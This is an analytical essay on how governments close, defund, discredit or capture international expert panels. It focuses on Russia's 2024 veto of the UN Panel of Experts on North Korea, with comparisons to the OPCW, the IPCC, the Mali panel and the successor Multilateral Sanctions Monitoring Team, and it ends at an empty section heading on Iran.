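# Political attacks on international expert panels and their technical findings

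## What do international expert panels do, and how can governments undermine them?

An international expert panel is a group of specialists whom governments appoint, through an international body, to investigate or assess technical facts. One panel may trace the companies that help a country evade sanctions, another may test blood and soil for traces of a nerve agent, and another may review the published research on climate change. Their findings may show that a government has broken sanctions, or strengthen the case for rules that would cost its industries a great deal, so governments sometimes attack the panels. In 2024 Russia ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A long dispute followed the international investigation of an alleged chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had to defend its credibility for much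 of its existence. States other than Russia, including the United States, have also attacked panels.

### Why governments delegate, and why they keep hold

Political scientists usually describe such panels with principal-agent theory, a theory from economics about what happens when one party (the principal) has another (the agent) act on its behalf. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal must be able to revoke. By this definition, governments that delegate authority to a panel keep the power to end it.

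*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) argues that states want such bodies to be centralized and independent. For technical facts, centralization saves every government from gathering the same evidence separately, and independence gives governments that distrust one another a reason to believe the result. Alter, writing about international courts, cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's point that an agent "bound to follow the directions of the delegating politician" cannot make that politician's commitments any more believable. Likewise, if a government could dictate what a panel found about that government's conduct, other governments would not have much reason to believe it.

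But an independent agent may do things its principals dislike. The theory calls this agency slack, which includes both laziness and bending policy toward the agent's own preferences. Principals guard against it by screening candidates, monitoring the work and punishing deviation. States have strengthened their oversight of international bureaucracies partly because they thought some had overstepped their mandates, according to *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt et al., 2022). That worry may well be honest, but the tools for restraining a careless or partisan agent work just as well on an accurate one. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to collect evidence, but they had little real autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for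 specific results.

The founding of the IPCC in 1988 shows both motives. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* recounts that its predecessor was an advisory group of six experts, whom one observer likened to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations that had nominated them. Bert Bolin, later the IPCC's first chair, argued that many developing countries did not trust assessments they had played no part in. The United States had other reasons for wanting governments involved. Its Department of Energy had rejected the report of a 1985 scientific conference at Villach, Austria, because government officials had not written it, and Skodvin thinks Washington probably also wanted more control over any discussion of action on emissions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* likewise says that the Reagan administration feared even stronger statements from independent scientists.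 The resulting panel has states as its members. Jean Ripert, who chaired the later climate treaty negotiations, credited this design with educating officials and making them more ready to negotiate.

### A sanctions monitor, an inspection body and a scientific assessment

The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea monitored sanctions. The Security Council asked the Secretary-General to create it in *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, after a North Korean nuclear test. Its job was to gather and analyse information on how states were carrying out the sanctions, "in particular incidents of non-compliance", and to recommend improvements to the Council and to the Committee that oversaw the sanctions. The resolution allowed for up to seven experts; the panel later had eight, in fields such as missiles, finance and shipping. The panel produced two reports a year. Banks and insurers used them to freeze the assets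 of companies and individuals, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' analysis *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* (2024), and until 2017 the panel's recommendations helped the Council to write further sanctions.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a permanent inspection body established by a treaty with 193 member states. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that those states had declared (OPCW, 2024). It also investigates alleged attacks. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, set up in 2014, interviews casualties, doctors and witnesses, and collects samples, which it splits between laboratories that work independently of one another. The OPCW counts 74 alleged incidents in the mission's first 21 reports. The mission concluded that chemical weapons had been used or probably used in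 20 of them: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three.

The mission may establish whether an attack took place, but it has no authority to say who was behind it. Attribution is the job of another OPCW group, the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work in June 2019 (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*).

The IPCC produces scientific assessments and does not carry out investigations on the ground. Its authors read the existing literature, judge how strong the evidence is and report where experts agree or differ. Under the procedure set out in IPCC (2013), governments first agree on an outline. Scientists then draft the chapters, outside experts review them, and governments and experts together review a second draft. Finally, governments approve a short summary for policymakers. The IPCC accuses nobody in particular, but its conclusions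 bear on what almost every country may have to spend.

### What a panel needs from governments

Attacks on panels take four forms. Closure means ending a panel or letting its authority run out. Defunding means withholding or blocking the money, staff or budget approval it needs. Discrediting means trying to make others disbelieve a panel or its findings, whether or not the evidence is sound. Capture means gaining enough influence over a panel's leaders, members, methods or wording to steer its findings. The forms available to a government depend on what the panel needs from governments.

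A panel needs a mandate, the formal decision that creates it, sets its task and often fixes its end date. The Panel of Experts began with a one-year mandate, which the Council renewed annually until 30 April 2024, according to the United Nations. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. A veto normally stops the Council from doing something new, but when a panel's mandate is due to expire, a veto of its renewal can shut the panel down. The Council set no expiry date for the main sanctions, and they remain binding with no panel to monitor them.

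The OPCW would be much harder to close in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* lets the conference of member states decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if 24 hours of trying for consensus fail. The organisation's smaller governing body also has a two-thirds rule, although in practice it has mostly worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. A strict consensus rule, under which nothing passes while any member objects, would give every member the blocking power that only five states have in the Security Council.

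Governments can weaken a panel by restricting its funding. Donations from governments fund the IPCC, and its member states must agree on all its spending. Hughes, in *Governments*, concludes that this gives them the final say over whether the organisation continues. On North Korea, PISM reports that Russia and China limited the Panel of Experts' funding and imposed administrative restrictions that made it hard to investigate on their territory. Defunding suits a government that lacks the votes to close a panel or would rather not vote publicly to do so. The panel continues to work, but it makes fewer trips and its reports are less detailed.

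Governments can capture a panel through its appointments. The Secretary-General chose the North Korea experts in consultation with the Committee, and they came from Council members, South Korea and Japan. According to PISM, the Chinese and Russian experts questioned colleagues' material that pointed to breaches by China and Russia, especially after 2019. Experts should challenge weak evidence, and PISM does not examine each objection, but it is suspicious when experts mainly doubt evidence against their own countries. The IPCC is partly protected because, although governments nominate authors, the scientists on its elected Bureau choose among them and may add others known through their publications. Governments that want to influence the choice of authors therefore have a reason to try to influence the Bureau's election.

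Inspectors and monitors are weakest in their access to evidence. In the 2009 resolution, the Security Council merely "urges" states to supply the Panel of Experts with information, and only a few dozen countries reported regularly. In Syria, the Fact-Finding Mission works partly under terms of reference that the OPCW agreed with the Syrian authorities, as the OPCW (2024) noted when it closed an inquiry at Al-Yarmouk. Syria later refused visas to members of the attribution team, according to Ajel News' *Syria rejects chemical weapons investigations*. Denying access is not itself one of the four attacks, but it makes discrediting easier, because investigators must then rely on samples and witnesses that reach them some other way, and the government that kept them out can criticize them for it. The IPCC hardly has this problem, since most of the material it uses is already published.

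The IPCC is also vulnerable to capture when governments approve its text. Under its rules, governments *accept* the long chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without arguing over each sentence, but they *approve* the summary for policymakers line by line. *Politics of Approval* describes the approval session as the last opportunity "to contain, control or elevate" the meaning of the text. Governments do not all get an equal say. At an IPCC plenary in South Korea in 2010, Hughes found that ten countries made 64 per cent of the interventions from the floor, in a room less than half full.

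As a safeguard, the summary must agree with the chapters, and the scientists remain responsible for what the chapters contain. But after governments have accepted the chapters, authors may still change them to match the summary, as long as they list the changes in writing. Wording that diplomats agreed on can therefore end up in the scientific chapters.

Then someone has to publish the findings. The Panel of Experts had to submit its reports to the Committee, which discussed them before they went to the Security Council. A government that can delay a report can bargain over its contents, so controlling the release date can also be a means of capture. The OPCW puts all the Fact-Finding Mission's reports on its website. Once a report is final, the IPCC also posts the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, which makes quiet alterations easier to catch.

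A panel's reputation is the easiest thing to attack, because discrediting a panel requires no vote, budget or committee seat. Governments, companies and private citizens can all do it. It also works on published reports, which closing the panel does not affect. Skodvin observes that policymakers may take a lack of scientific consensus as a justification for delay, so an attacker may only need to make a finding look unsettled, not prove it false.

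### Telling an attack from justified criticism

Expert panels make mistakes, and some of their critics are right. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report contained errors that drew heavy press scrutiny. After an independent review, the IPCC changed its procedures for preparing reports, expressing uncertainty and handling errors (IPCC, 2026). Dismissing all of that criticism as sabotage would have meant defending the errors. A critic's motive is also a poor guide to whether the criticism is correct, because a government with plenty to hide can still find a real flaw.

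It is more useful to look at how the critic behaves, and to ask three questions:

1. Does the critic engage the evidence, by naming the sample, calculation or source that is supposed to be wrong?
2. Does the critic accept a fair procedure for settling the matter?
3. Would the critic accept the result if it went the other way?

A fair procedure is one that neither side controls and whose rules are set before anyone knows the outcome. Examples include splitting a sample between independent laboratories and having outsiders review disputed passages. A critic may reasonably refuse to let a panel judge its own work and still pass the test by proposing another procedure that could rule against the critic.

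The last question is the hardest because it concerns something that has not happened yet, but the critic's past conduct offers some evidence. It helps to know whether the critic has accepted the panel's answers to its objections or just raised new ones, and whether it trusts the same methods when the findings implicate someone else. The OPCW's attribution team has blamed Syria for attacks in 2017 and the Islamic State group for a mustard attack at Marea in 2015. A government that accepted the Marea finding but dismissed the findings against Syria would need to explain what the team did differently.

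Governments may also close a panel because its work is done or costs too much, so the test should not count every non-renewal as an attack. A single episode can also contain both criticism and attack. In the 1980s, the complaint that six experts could not speak for the world was fair and had an obvious remedy. The Energy Department's objection to the Villach report concerned only who had written it and did not address the evidence. It makes more sense to test each claim separately than to reach a single verdict on the government.

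### The proposed AI weapons-risk review panel

The same questions arise for a proposed AI weapons-risk review panel. This international panel would check governments' own assessments of how much AI models help people to mount cyberattacks or develop weapons, beyond what they could manage without them. This added ability is called uplift. AI built for civilian use can help people do both, though experts disagree about how likely and how severe this is, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), reports. SIPRI describes many of the international talks on AI and security as exploratory. In April 2026 the agenda of a conference by CNS (2026), a nonproliferation research centre, still included the question of what kinds of international mechanism might reduce the risk of AI helping people to acquire nuclear and biological weapons. None of the nearest existing efforts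 checks governments' assessments. The UN's new scientific panel on AI synthesises existing research, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), and the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, also reviews published science, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) records a simulated advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention that took AI as its trial subject but did not try to formulate recommendations. A panel that checked governments' assessments would, like the OPCW's inspectors, need access to things that states would rather keep secret, and like the IPCC it would have to reach judgements on science that is still uncertain.

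## How did Russia end the UN panel on North Korea sanctions?

The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea is the clearest recent case of a panel being closed. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024, and its eight members stopped work at the end of April. Russia had voted for every earlier renewal, but it had also tried for years to influence what the panel published. Seven months before the veto, it had closed the UN panel on Mali in much the same way.

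### The panel and its evidence

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 but had no panel to investigate breaches until 2009. The panel delivered twenty reports over the next fifteen years, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024), an analysis for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. Unusually for a UN sanctions panel, seven of the eight seats customarily went to experts from Japan, South Korea and the Council's five permanent members. The experts' UN contracts required them to be impartial, but Green and colleagues mention long-standing suspicions that some were not entirely independent of their governments.

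If the panel's Russian and Chinese experts endorsed a finding, it was harder for Moscow and Beijing to call it Western propaganda. Most states accepted the reports as impartial and reliable.

Since the panel could not make anyone answer its questions, it worked largely from satellite images, shipping data, published research and whatever governments chose to send. Its midterm report for 2021, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021), shows how cautious the experts could be. They recorded vehicles coming and going at Kangson, which some people suspect is a secret uranium enrichment site, but wrote that they could not confirm what the building was for. They found 11 scientific papers that North Korean institutions had published with Chinese universities in 2019, asked China about them, and printed China's denial of any prohibited cooperation. More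 than half of the panel's requests for information got no answer.

The panel's final report, published on 7 March 2024, was 615 pages long. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), a review by a writer who had worked on sanctions, highlights its main findings. By the end of September 2023, North Korea's tankers had made 87 deliveries, and the country had probably imported two or three times as much oil as the UN allowed for the whole year. Fifty-five countries called for action, but Russia and China blocked it. The panel was also investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, which may have earned North Korea about $3 billion over six years, and had tracked ships carrying containers from North Korea to Russia.

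### The altered report of 2018

The panel's final report for 2010–2011 stayed unpublished because China had concerns about it, according to the *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work. In 2018 Russia went further and got the panel to change the text of a report.

In early August, the panel gave its midterm report to the sanctions committee, which has the same fifteen members as the Council. The report described breaches of the sanctions by Russians, and Russia objected to parts of it and complained about leaks from the committee to the press. Russia blocked the report that month, according to NK News, a specialist news site. The panel had until 7 September to submit the report to the Council, and it adopted some of Russia's amendments before doing so. An anonymous diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Accuses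 Russia of Covering Up Breaches of N.Korea Sanctions* (2018) said the new version left out some references to Russians accused of breaching the sanctions.

The report could go to other UN members only if no Council member objected within two days, and the United States objected. Its ambassador, Nikki Haley, told the Council on 17 September that Russia had apparently threatened to block the report's release unless the panel hid the evidence of Russian breaches. "To our deep regret, the Panel agreed," she said, according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2018).

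Russia did not deny asking for changes. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the first version had not been objective or impartial enough, and that the experts had properly reviewed comments from Russia and other committee members before accepting them, as UN News' *Signs that North Korea is ‘maintaining nuclear weapons programme’* reports. So both governments agreed that the panel had changed the text after hearing from Russia, but they disagreed about whether Russia had persuaded or coerced the experts. The claim of a threat comes from the American side. A panel ought to correct a draft when a government points out a mistake. But Haley said that the evidence was gone from the public section of the report. If the panel only moved it out of public view, that would protect Russia's reputation without correcting any error.

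Sweden's ambassador told the same meeting that governments must never try to influence the panel's findings and should settle their differences through discussion in the committee. But Russia had already raised its objections there. Publication needed every member's agreement, so any member could demand changes in return for its consent.

The United States used the same rule to block the altered report. Haley wanted the panel to submit its original version, and she had a reasonable case that publishing the altered one would reward the pressure. At the end of October the report was still unpublished, according to Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018). This was an awkward result, because the block kept the whole report from the public when Russia had wanted only some passages withheld, although the press had already obtained some of the findings.

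### Dissent inside the panel

By 2021 the experts themselves were also arguing. In that year's midterm report, two unnamed members disagreed with the other six in footnotes, one of which concerned the legal status of places named in quoted material. In *North Korea*, a US Senate speech that drew on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Grassley (2021) complained of a demand that any mention of a company with "Taiwan" in its name should describe Taiwan as a province of China.

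Another, more important footnote concerned two weapons that North Korea launched on 25 March 2021. Relying on information from governments, the panel identified them as a new type of short-range ballistic missile. The Council forbids North Korea to use ballistic missile technology, so the identification amounted to a finding that it had broken the rules. The two dissenters wrote that the "nature and technology of the projectiles" were not clear, but did not suggest what else the projectiles might have been. Green and colleagues attribute the dissenting footnotes to the Chinese expert and call the step highly unusual.

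Still, a footnote is a fairly honest way to disagree, since readers can see both positions and judge for themselves. An objection that keeps a finding out of the report altogether is worse. Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the panel from May 2021 to April 2023, said this happened regularly. In Daum News' *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*, he accuses the Chinese and Russian members of "misusing the principle of consensus" and often giving no justification for their objections. He thought the reports still contained a wealth of detail about individual companies and people, but the panel could not write that major states were not implementing the sanctions.

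NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* reports that Penton-Voak lost the coordinator's post in a dispute over his role, which gave him a grievance. But Green and colleagues corroborate PISM's account of the two experts' objections, and the 2021 footnotes can be checked. Penton-Voak wanted the UN to treat the two members' conduct as a breach of contract. This would have been hard to prove, because an expert following government orders and one who is genuinely sceptical may raise the same objection.

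In 2023 one of the panel's reports leaked before it reached the Council, and Chinese officials said this cast doubt on the experts' respect for confidentiality. Russia had made a similar complaint in 2018. The complaint was fair, because governments that send intelligence to a panel need to know that it will stay private. But a leak has no bearing on whether a report is accurate, and the UN could have investigated it without closing the panel.

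Russia tried to narrow the panel's work when the mandate came up for renewal in March 2023, according to *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024). Council members could not agree on any substantive change, so they extended the mandate unchanged, with Russia and China voting in favour. A dispute over whether the panel had the authority to write separate reports on particular incidents, such as missile launches, continued into the new mandate. In its *March 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024), Security Council Report still expected the Council to extend the mandate.

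### The Mali veto

A dispute over the UN panel on Mali in August 2023 had been a warning. In 2017, at the request of Mali's government, the Council had imposed sanctions on people obstructing a peace agreement, and a panel of experts monitored the sanctions. By 2023 a transitional government held power and Russian fighters from the Wagner Group, a private military company, were operating in the country. The panel's report of 3 August found that Malian soldiers and foreign security personnel, presumably from Wagner, had committed sexual violence that appeared to be systematic. Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023) says the Malian government then asked the Council to end the sanctions and accused the panel of "hostile, biased reports". The government had revoked the experts' visas in June 2022, so they had been unable to visit Mali for over a year.

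On 30 August France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing both the sanctions and the panel. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the proposal. Russia's own draft would have kept the sanctions for one last year but dissolved the panel. Only Russia voted for it, Japan voted against, and the other thirteen abstained, according to the United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure*. Both the sanctions and the panel then lapsed.

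Russia argued that Mali, which had originally asked for the sanctions, now wanted them lifted, and Nebenzia said it was pointless to impose supervision on a country against its will. But the three African members of the Council, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, had considered Mali's request and voted to continue. Russia's own draft is also hard to reconcile with its concern for Mali's wishes, because it would have kept the sanctions and removed only the investigators. The American representative said Moscow wanted to stop the publication of uncomfortable facts about Wagner, and the draft is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

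### The negotiations of March 2024

According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), the United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea, circulated a draft resolution on 26 February to renew the panel. Council members held three rounds of negotiations, and on 15 March the United States put a third draft "under silence", meaning that it would count as agreed if nobody objected by a deadline. China and Russia objected, and they objected again to a fourth draft on 21 March. The United States scheduled a vote on a fifth draft for the next day, postponed it shortly beforehand to allow more talks, and brought the same text back on 28 March.

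Russia's main demand was a sunset clause, under which the sanctions themselves would expire every year unless the Council renewed them. China wanted the panel to report less often, with no midterm report, and the Council to hold fewer regular meetings on North Korea. It also wanted the sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before they went to the Council. Because the committee works by consensus, this would have given each of its fifteen members, including Russia and China, a standing right to withhold endorsement until the experts removed whatever it disliked. Russia had already done this informally in 2018.

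Most Council members opposed these demands, but the final draft gave some ground:

- The Council would declare itself ready to review, by 30 April 2025, whether the sanctions were still appropriate.
- The midterm report would be confidential, with an oral briefing for the rest of the UN's members.
- The committee would report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90.
- The panel would keep the committee "informed" of North Korean breaches. South Korea had wanted the text to confirm that the panel could write reports on specific incidents.

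Keeping the midterm report confidential was meant mainly to satisfy China, which disliked public reports about Chinese companies that had broken the sanctions. Green and colleagues explain that the United States, Japan and South Korea hoped China would talk Russia out of a veto, or at least vote in favour and leave Russia isolated. Chinese diplomats replied that they had no such leverage over Russia. They also seem to have been surprised by the sunset clause, although China supported the idea of a yearly review.

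Other members kept hoping for a deal, or for a plain extension like the one in 2023, until Russia made its intentions clear just before the vote. Thirteen members voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. Many diplomats concluded that Russia had planned to veto all along and had chosen a demand the United States could not accept. That seems likely, though Russia may instead have wanted the sunset clause, thought it had a small chance of getting it, and been content to close the panel otherwise.

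In April Russia said it would propose extending the panel's mandate for another year if the Council also declared that it had to decide on updating the sanctions. Russia circulated a draft on 12 April and appeared to have paused the talks by 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). The panel's mandate expired that day.

### How a yearly mandate gave Russia the power to abolish the panel

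A substantive Security Council resolution needs at least nine votes and no veto. If the Council cannot agree on one, existing measures stay in force until any end date already set for them. The North Korea sanctions have no end date, so they continue when the Council disagrees. Russia and China can veto new sanctions, and the United States, Britain and France can veto any attempt to lift the existing ones.

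The panel's mandate had an end date, so the panel would close if the Security Council failed to agree on renewing it. To abolish the panel in the middle of a mandate, in the summer of 2023 for example, Russia would have needed a new resolution, with votes from eight other countries and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. It would have had no chance. By March 2024 the mandate was about to expire, and Russia could close the panel by vetoing the renewal. It did so, although the vote was 13 to 1 in favor of renewal.

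The sunset clause would have made the sanctions depend on renewal, as the panel already did. From 2025, any permanent member could have ended the UN's strictest sanctions regime by vetoing its renewal. The concession on offer, a promise to review the sanctions, carried no such risk because the sanctions would continue even if the review changed nothing. The sanctions on Mali did have an end date, and Russia's veto ended both them and the panel monitoring them.

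Russia's complaint about open-ended sanctions has some force, though. If fourteen members of the Council decided that the sanctions on North Korea had failed, the United States could still use its veto to keep them in place indefinitely. China's representative said that sanctions "should not be set in stone", and it is not obvious why the panel's mandate should need renewing every year when the sanctions it monitors do not. One answer is that Russia agreed to these terms when it repeatedly voted for open-ended sanctions, which North Korea could get lifted by giving up its nuclear weapons. Without an end date, North Korea cannot wait for the sanctions to expire because the Council is too divided to renew them.

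With the panel gone, the sanctions committee may still gather evidence, but it decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop its chair from even inviting an outside speaker.

### Russia's case against the panel

Before the vote, Nebenzia criticised both the sanctions and the panel, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. He said the sanctions were "detached from reality", had not achieved their aims or encouraged dialogue, and placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He called the panel a weapon of the West and said it printed biased information, analysed newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs, and spent its time on trivial matters.

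Much of what he said about the sanctions is defensible, but it is not a reason to close the panel. North Korea has almost certainly enlarged its nuclear arsenal since 2006. South Korean officials believe that the sanctions slowed the programme and bought time, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate. At a briefing a week before the vote, the committee's chair acknowledged that the measures "ask a lot from Member States" (UN 1718 Committee, 2024). The best evidence for arguing that the sanctions were failing was in the panel's reports of smuggled oil and stolen cryptocurrency. Russia had also contributed to the failure by blocking action on the oil.

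The panel also considered the sanctions' effect on civilians. In September 2023 it recommended that the Council consider exempting some banned exports so that the proceeds could pay for humanitarian supplies, which suggests that it was not merely a weapon of the West. Its record on the subject was uneven, however. NK News' *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions* describes a draft report that contained no analysis of that impact because the experts could not agree on one.

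The criticism of the panel's sources is stronger. The panel did use press reports and commercial satellite images, and many statements in its 2021 report rest on what "a Member State" told it. Readers cannot check a claim from an unnamed government, and governments choose which intelligence to share. Russia could reasonably have asked the panel to name more of its sources or to require a second source for serious accusations. The panel's defence is that it usually distinguished between what it had been told, what it had seen for itself and what it could not confirm.

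The reporting on Russia is the best test of the charge of bias, since a biased panel would have overstated its case there. The final report says that a Russian ship, the *Angara*, moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia, and that on 12 September 2023 it was delivering 300 of them to a Russian naval facility. The panel also published information suggesting that the cargo was explosive and that trains later took it to a military supply site near the front in Ukraine. Much of this came from governments, and nobody had opened a container. 38 North, which is scathing about Russia, concedes that there was no irrefutable direct evidence of weapons. The panel was more cautious than one would expect a propagandist to be. It wrote that it was still investigating, acknowledged that solid information about the scale of the trade was hard to get, and mentioned an allegation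 that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system too.

Russia's terms for keeping the panel are also hard to reconcile with its criticism. Fixing a biased panel would have meant changing its members or methods, but the sunset clause would have changed neither. Nor, apparently, would the April draft, which offered the panel another year in return for concessions on sanctions. Russia was willing to accept the panel's supposed bias if it got what it wanted on the sanctions themselves. This was an attack by the test of whether a critic accepts a fair way to settle the matter, even though some of Russia's criticisms were sound.

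Russia's motive is less certain. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea all connected the veto with Russia's purchases of North Korean arms, and South Korea's ambassador compared it to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The timing supports this explanation, as does the 2018 dispute, which also began with findings about Russians. But Russia had other reasons to end the panel, since it opposes Western sanctions in general and had less to gain from cooperating with Washington on anything after 2022. *Russia's Veto* (2024), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the veto as the third step in a longer effort, after Russia stopped complying with the North Korea sanctions and started blocking new ones. On that reading, Russia might have closed the panel even if the experts had never mentioned the *Angara*.

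Russia's veto ended the panel's reporting just as the evidence was improving. It came too late to suppress the final report, which the panel had published three weeks earlier. Trade with North Korea was already under way, and Howell (2024), in *Russia’s veto on UN sanctions monitoring will further embolden North Korea*, notes that North Korean tankers were collecting oil directly from Russia's far east that March. In April three of the experts travelled to Ukraine and concluded that debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January came from a North Korean Hwasong-11. Russian nationals appeared to have procured it, they added, which would breach the arms embargo. They sent their conclusions to the sanctions committee, and Reuters made them public on 29 April, the day before the panel closed. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which several governments later set up outside the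 UN, estimated that North Korea sent Russia about 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

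## Can a closed or blocked panel be replaced?

Russia's veto closed the Panel of Experts on North Korea, and eleven other governments now publish their own reports on the country. In an earlier case, Russia ended an investigative power in Syria through the Security Council, and OPCW members voted to restore it. The Iran and Yemen cases are less encouraging. Russia and China kept the UN's Iran panel empty for a year and then ended its mandate. The UN Human Rights Council voted in 2021 to end its expert group on Yemen, and nobody has replaced it.

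### North Korea: eleven governments take over

In October 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The team does not depend on a UN Security Council resolution, so Russia has no vote on whether it continues, who works for it or what it publishes.

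By September 2026 the team had published three reports, each on a single subject: North Korea's military cooperation with Russia (May 2025), its cyber operations and IT workers (October 2025), and its labourers abroad (September 2026). At its old rate of two reports a year, the Panel of Experts would have produced about four in that time, each covering the sanctions as a whole.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) draws on information from its member governments and on open sources. In *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it concedes that it cannot independently verify everything in the press reports it cites, but expresses "high confidence" in its conclusions. Before publication, it told 35 countries what it had found and gave them a chance to respond. That was fair to them, but the team printed only replies that offered new, substantive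 information or described action taken. A flat denial would presumably not have qualified, although the Panel of Experts had printed one from China.

The labour report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The ranges are wide because little of this can be observed directly. All but about 600 to 1,300 of the workers were in China and Russia, so the trade would hardly have shrunk even if every other country had sent its North Koreans home.

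The team has no Russian expert to object to its findings, so it can criticize Russia more freely than the Panel of Experts could. Eric Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, had complained that the panel could not write that major states were failing to implement the sanctions. The MSMT accuses the Russian government of running a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean workers, and reports that some of them build military drones in Russian factories.

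But the absence of Russian and Chinese experts also makes the findings easier to dismiss. The Panel of Experts relied on intelligence from governments too, but its members decided what to believe, and two of them came from Russia and China, the countries with most to lose. In the MSMT, the governments that supply the intelligence also publish the conclusions, and some of them then impose sanctions. The eleven members are the United States and ten of its allies or close partners, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Some Council members appear to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to Security Council Report, which suggests that the team could add members and explain more about how it works. The team's members seem to see the problem too. In their statement on the labour report, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement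 on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), they urge the Council to bring back the Panel of Experts with its old strength and structure.

North Korea attacks the team's standing more than its figures. *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (ThePrint, 2026) reports that in January 2026 it called the team's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN. *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reports that, after the labour report, it called the team a "ghost group" with American backing. North Korea had little reason to like the UN panel either, but it could not claim that panel was unconnected to the UN.

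In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the EU imposed new sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers. The eleven states and the EU welcomed the sanctions in a joint statement that also highlighted the team's findings, and North Korea replied that sanctions would "never work", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The team's last two reports covered the same subjects, so they probably helped bring about the sanctions. But the governments that imposed them already held much of the intelligence and could have acted without publishing it. Their sanctions also bind only people and companies under their jurisdiction, while a UN listing binds every member state.

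### Did evasion rise after the UN panel closed?

It probably did, but it is much harder to show that the panel's closure was the reason.

The most direct evidence comes from the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a Seoul-based group, and Data Desk, a British research group. They counted 783 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). Visits by sanctioned vessels to foreign ports rose from four to 25 over the same period. The groups argue that the coal trade has accelerated since Russia's veto.

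These numbers have serious limits. They compare 2025 with 2019, five years before the panel closed, so they cannot show when the increase happened. The ship count includes all large cargo vessels, not just those carrying coal. A count of sightings can also include the same ship several times, and it may rise because satellites photograph a port more often. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025. The human rights group calls that a bare minimum, since it would fill fewer than 40 bulk carriers. Either the estimate is far too low or most of the ships in the pictures were not exporting coal.

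Cryptocurrency theft also rose, but for a different reason, a single theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The MSMT estimated that North Korea stole $1.2 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). The US government later raised the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Without the Bybit theft, the 2025 total would be well below the 2024 total. It is hard to see how a UN panel's reports would have prevented that theft.

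Sanctions evasion was widespread while the panel still existed, as its reports on oil deliveries showed. Russia's growing partnership with North Korea would probably have increased the illicit trade even if the eight-member panel had continued. That partnership also led to the veto that closed the panel, or at least made it easier, so the effects of the partnership and the closure are almost impossible to separate. The closure also removed the best source for measuring later evasion.

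### Iran: a panel with no experts

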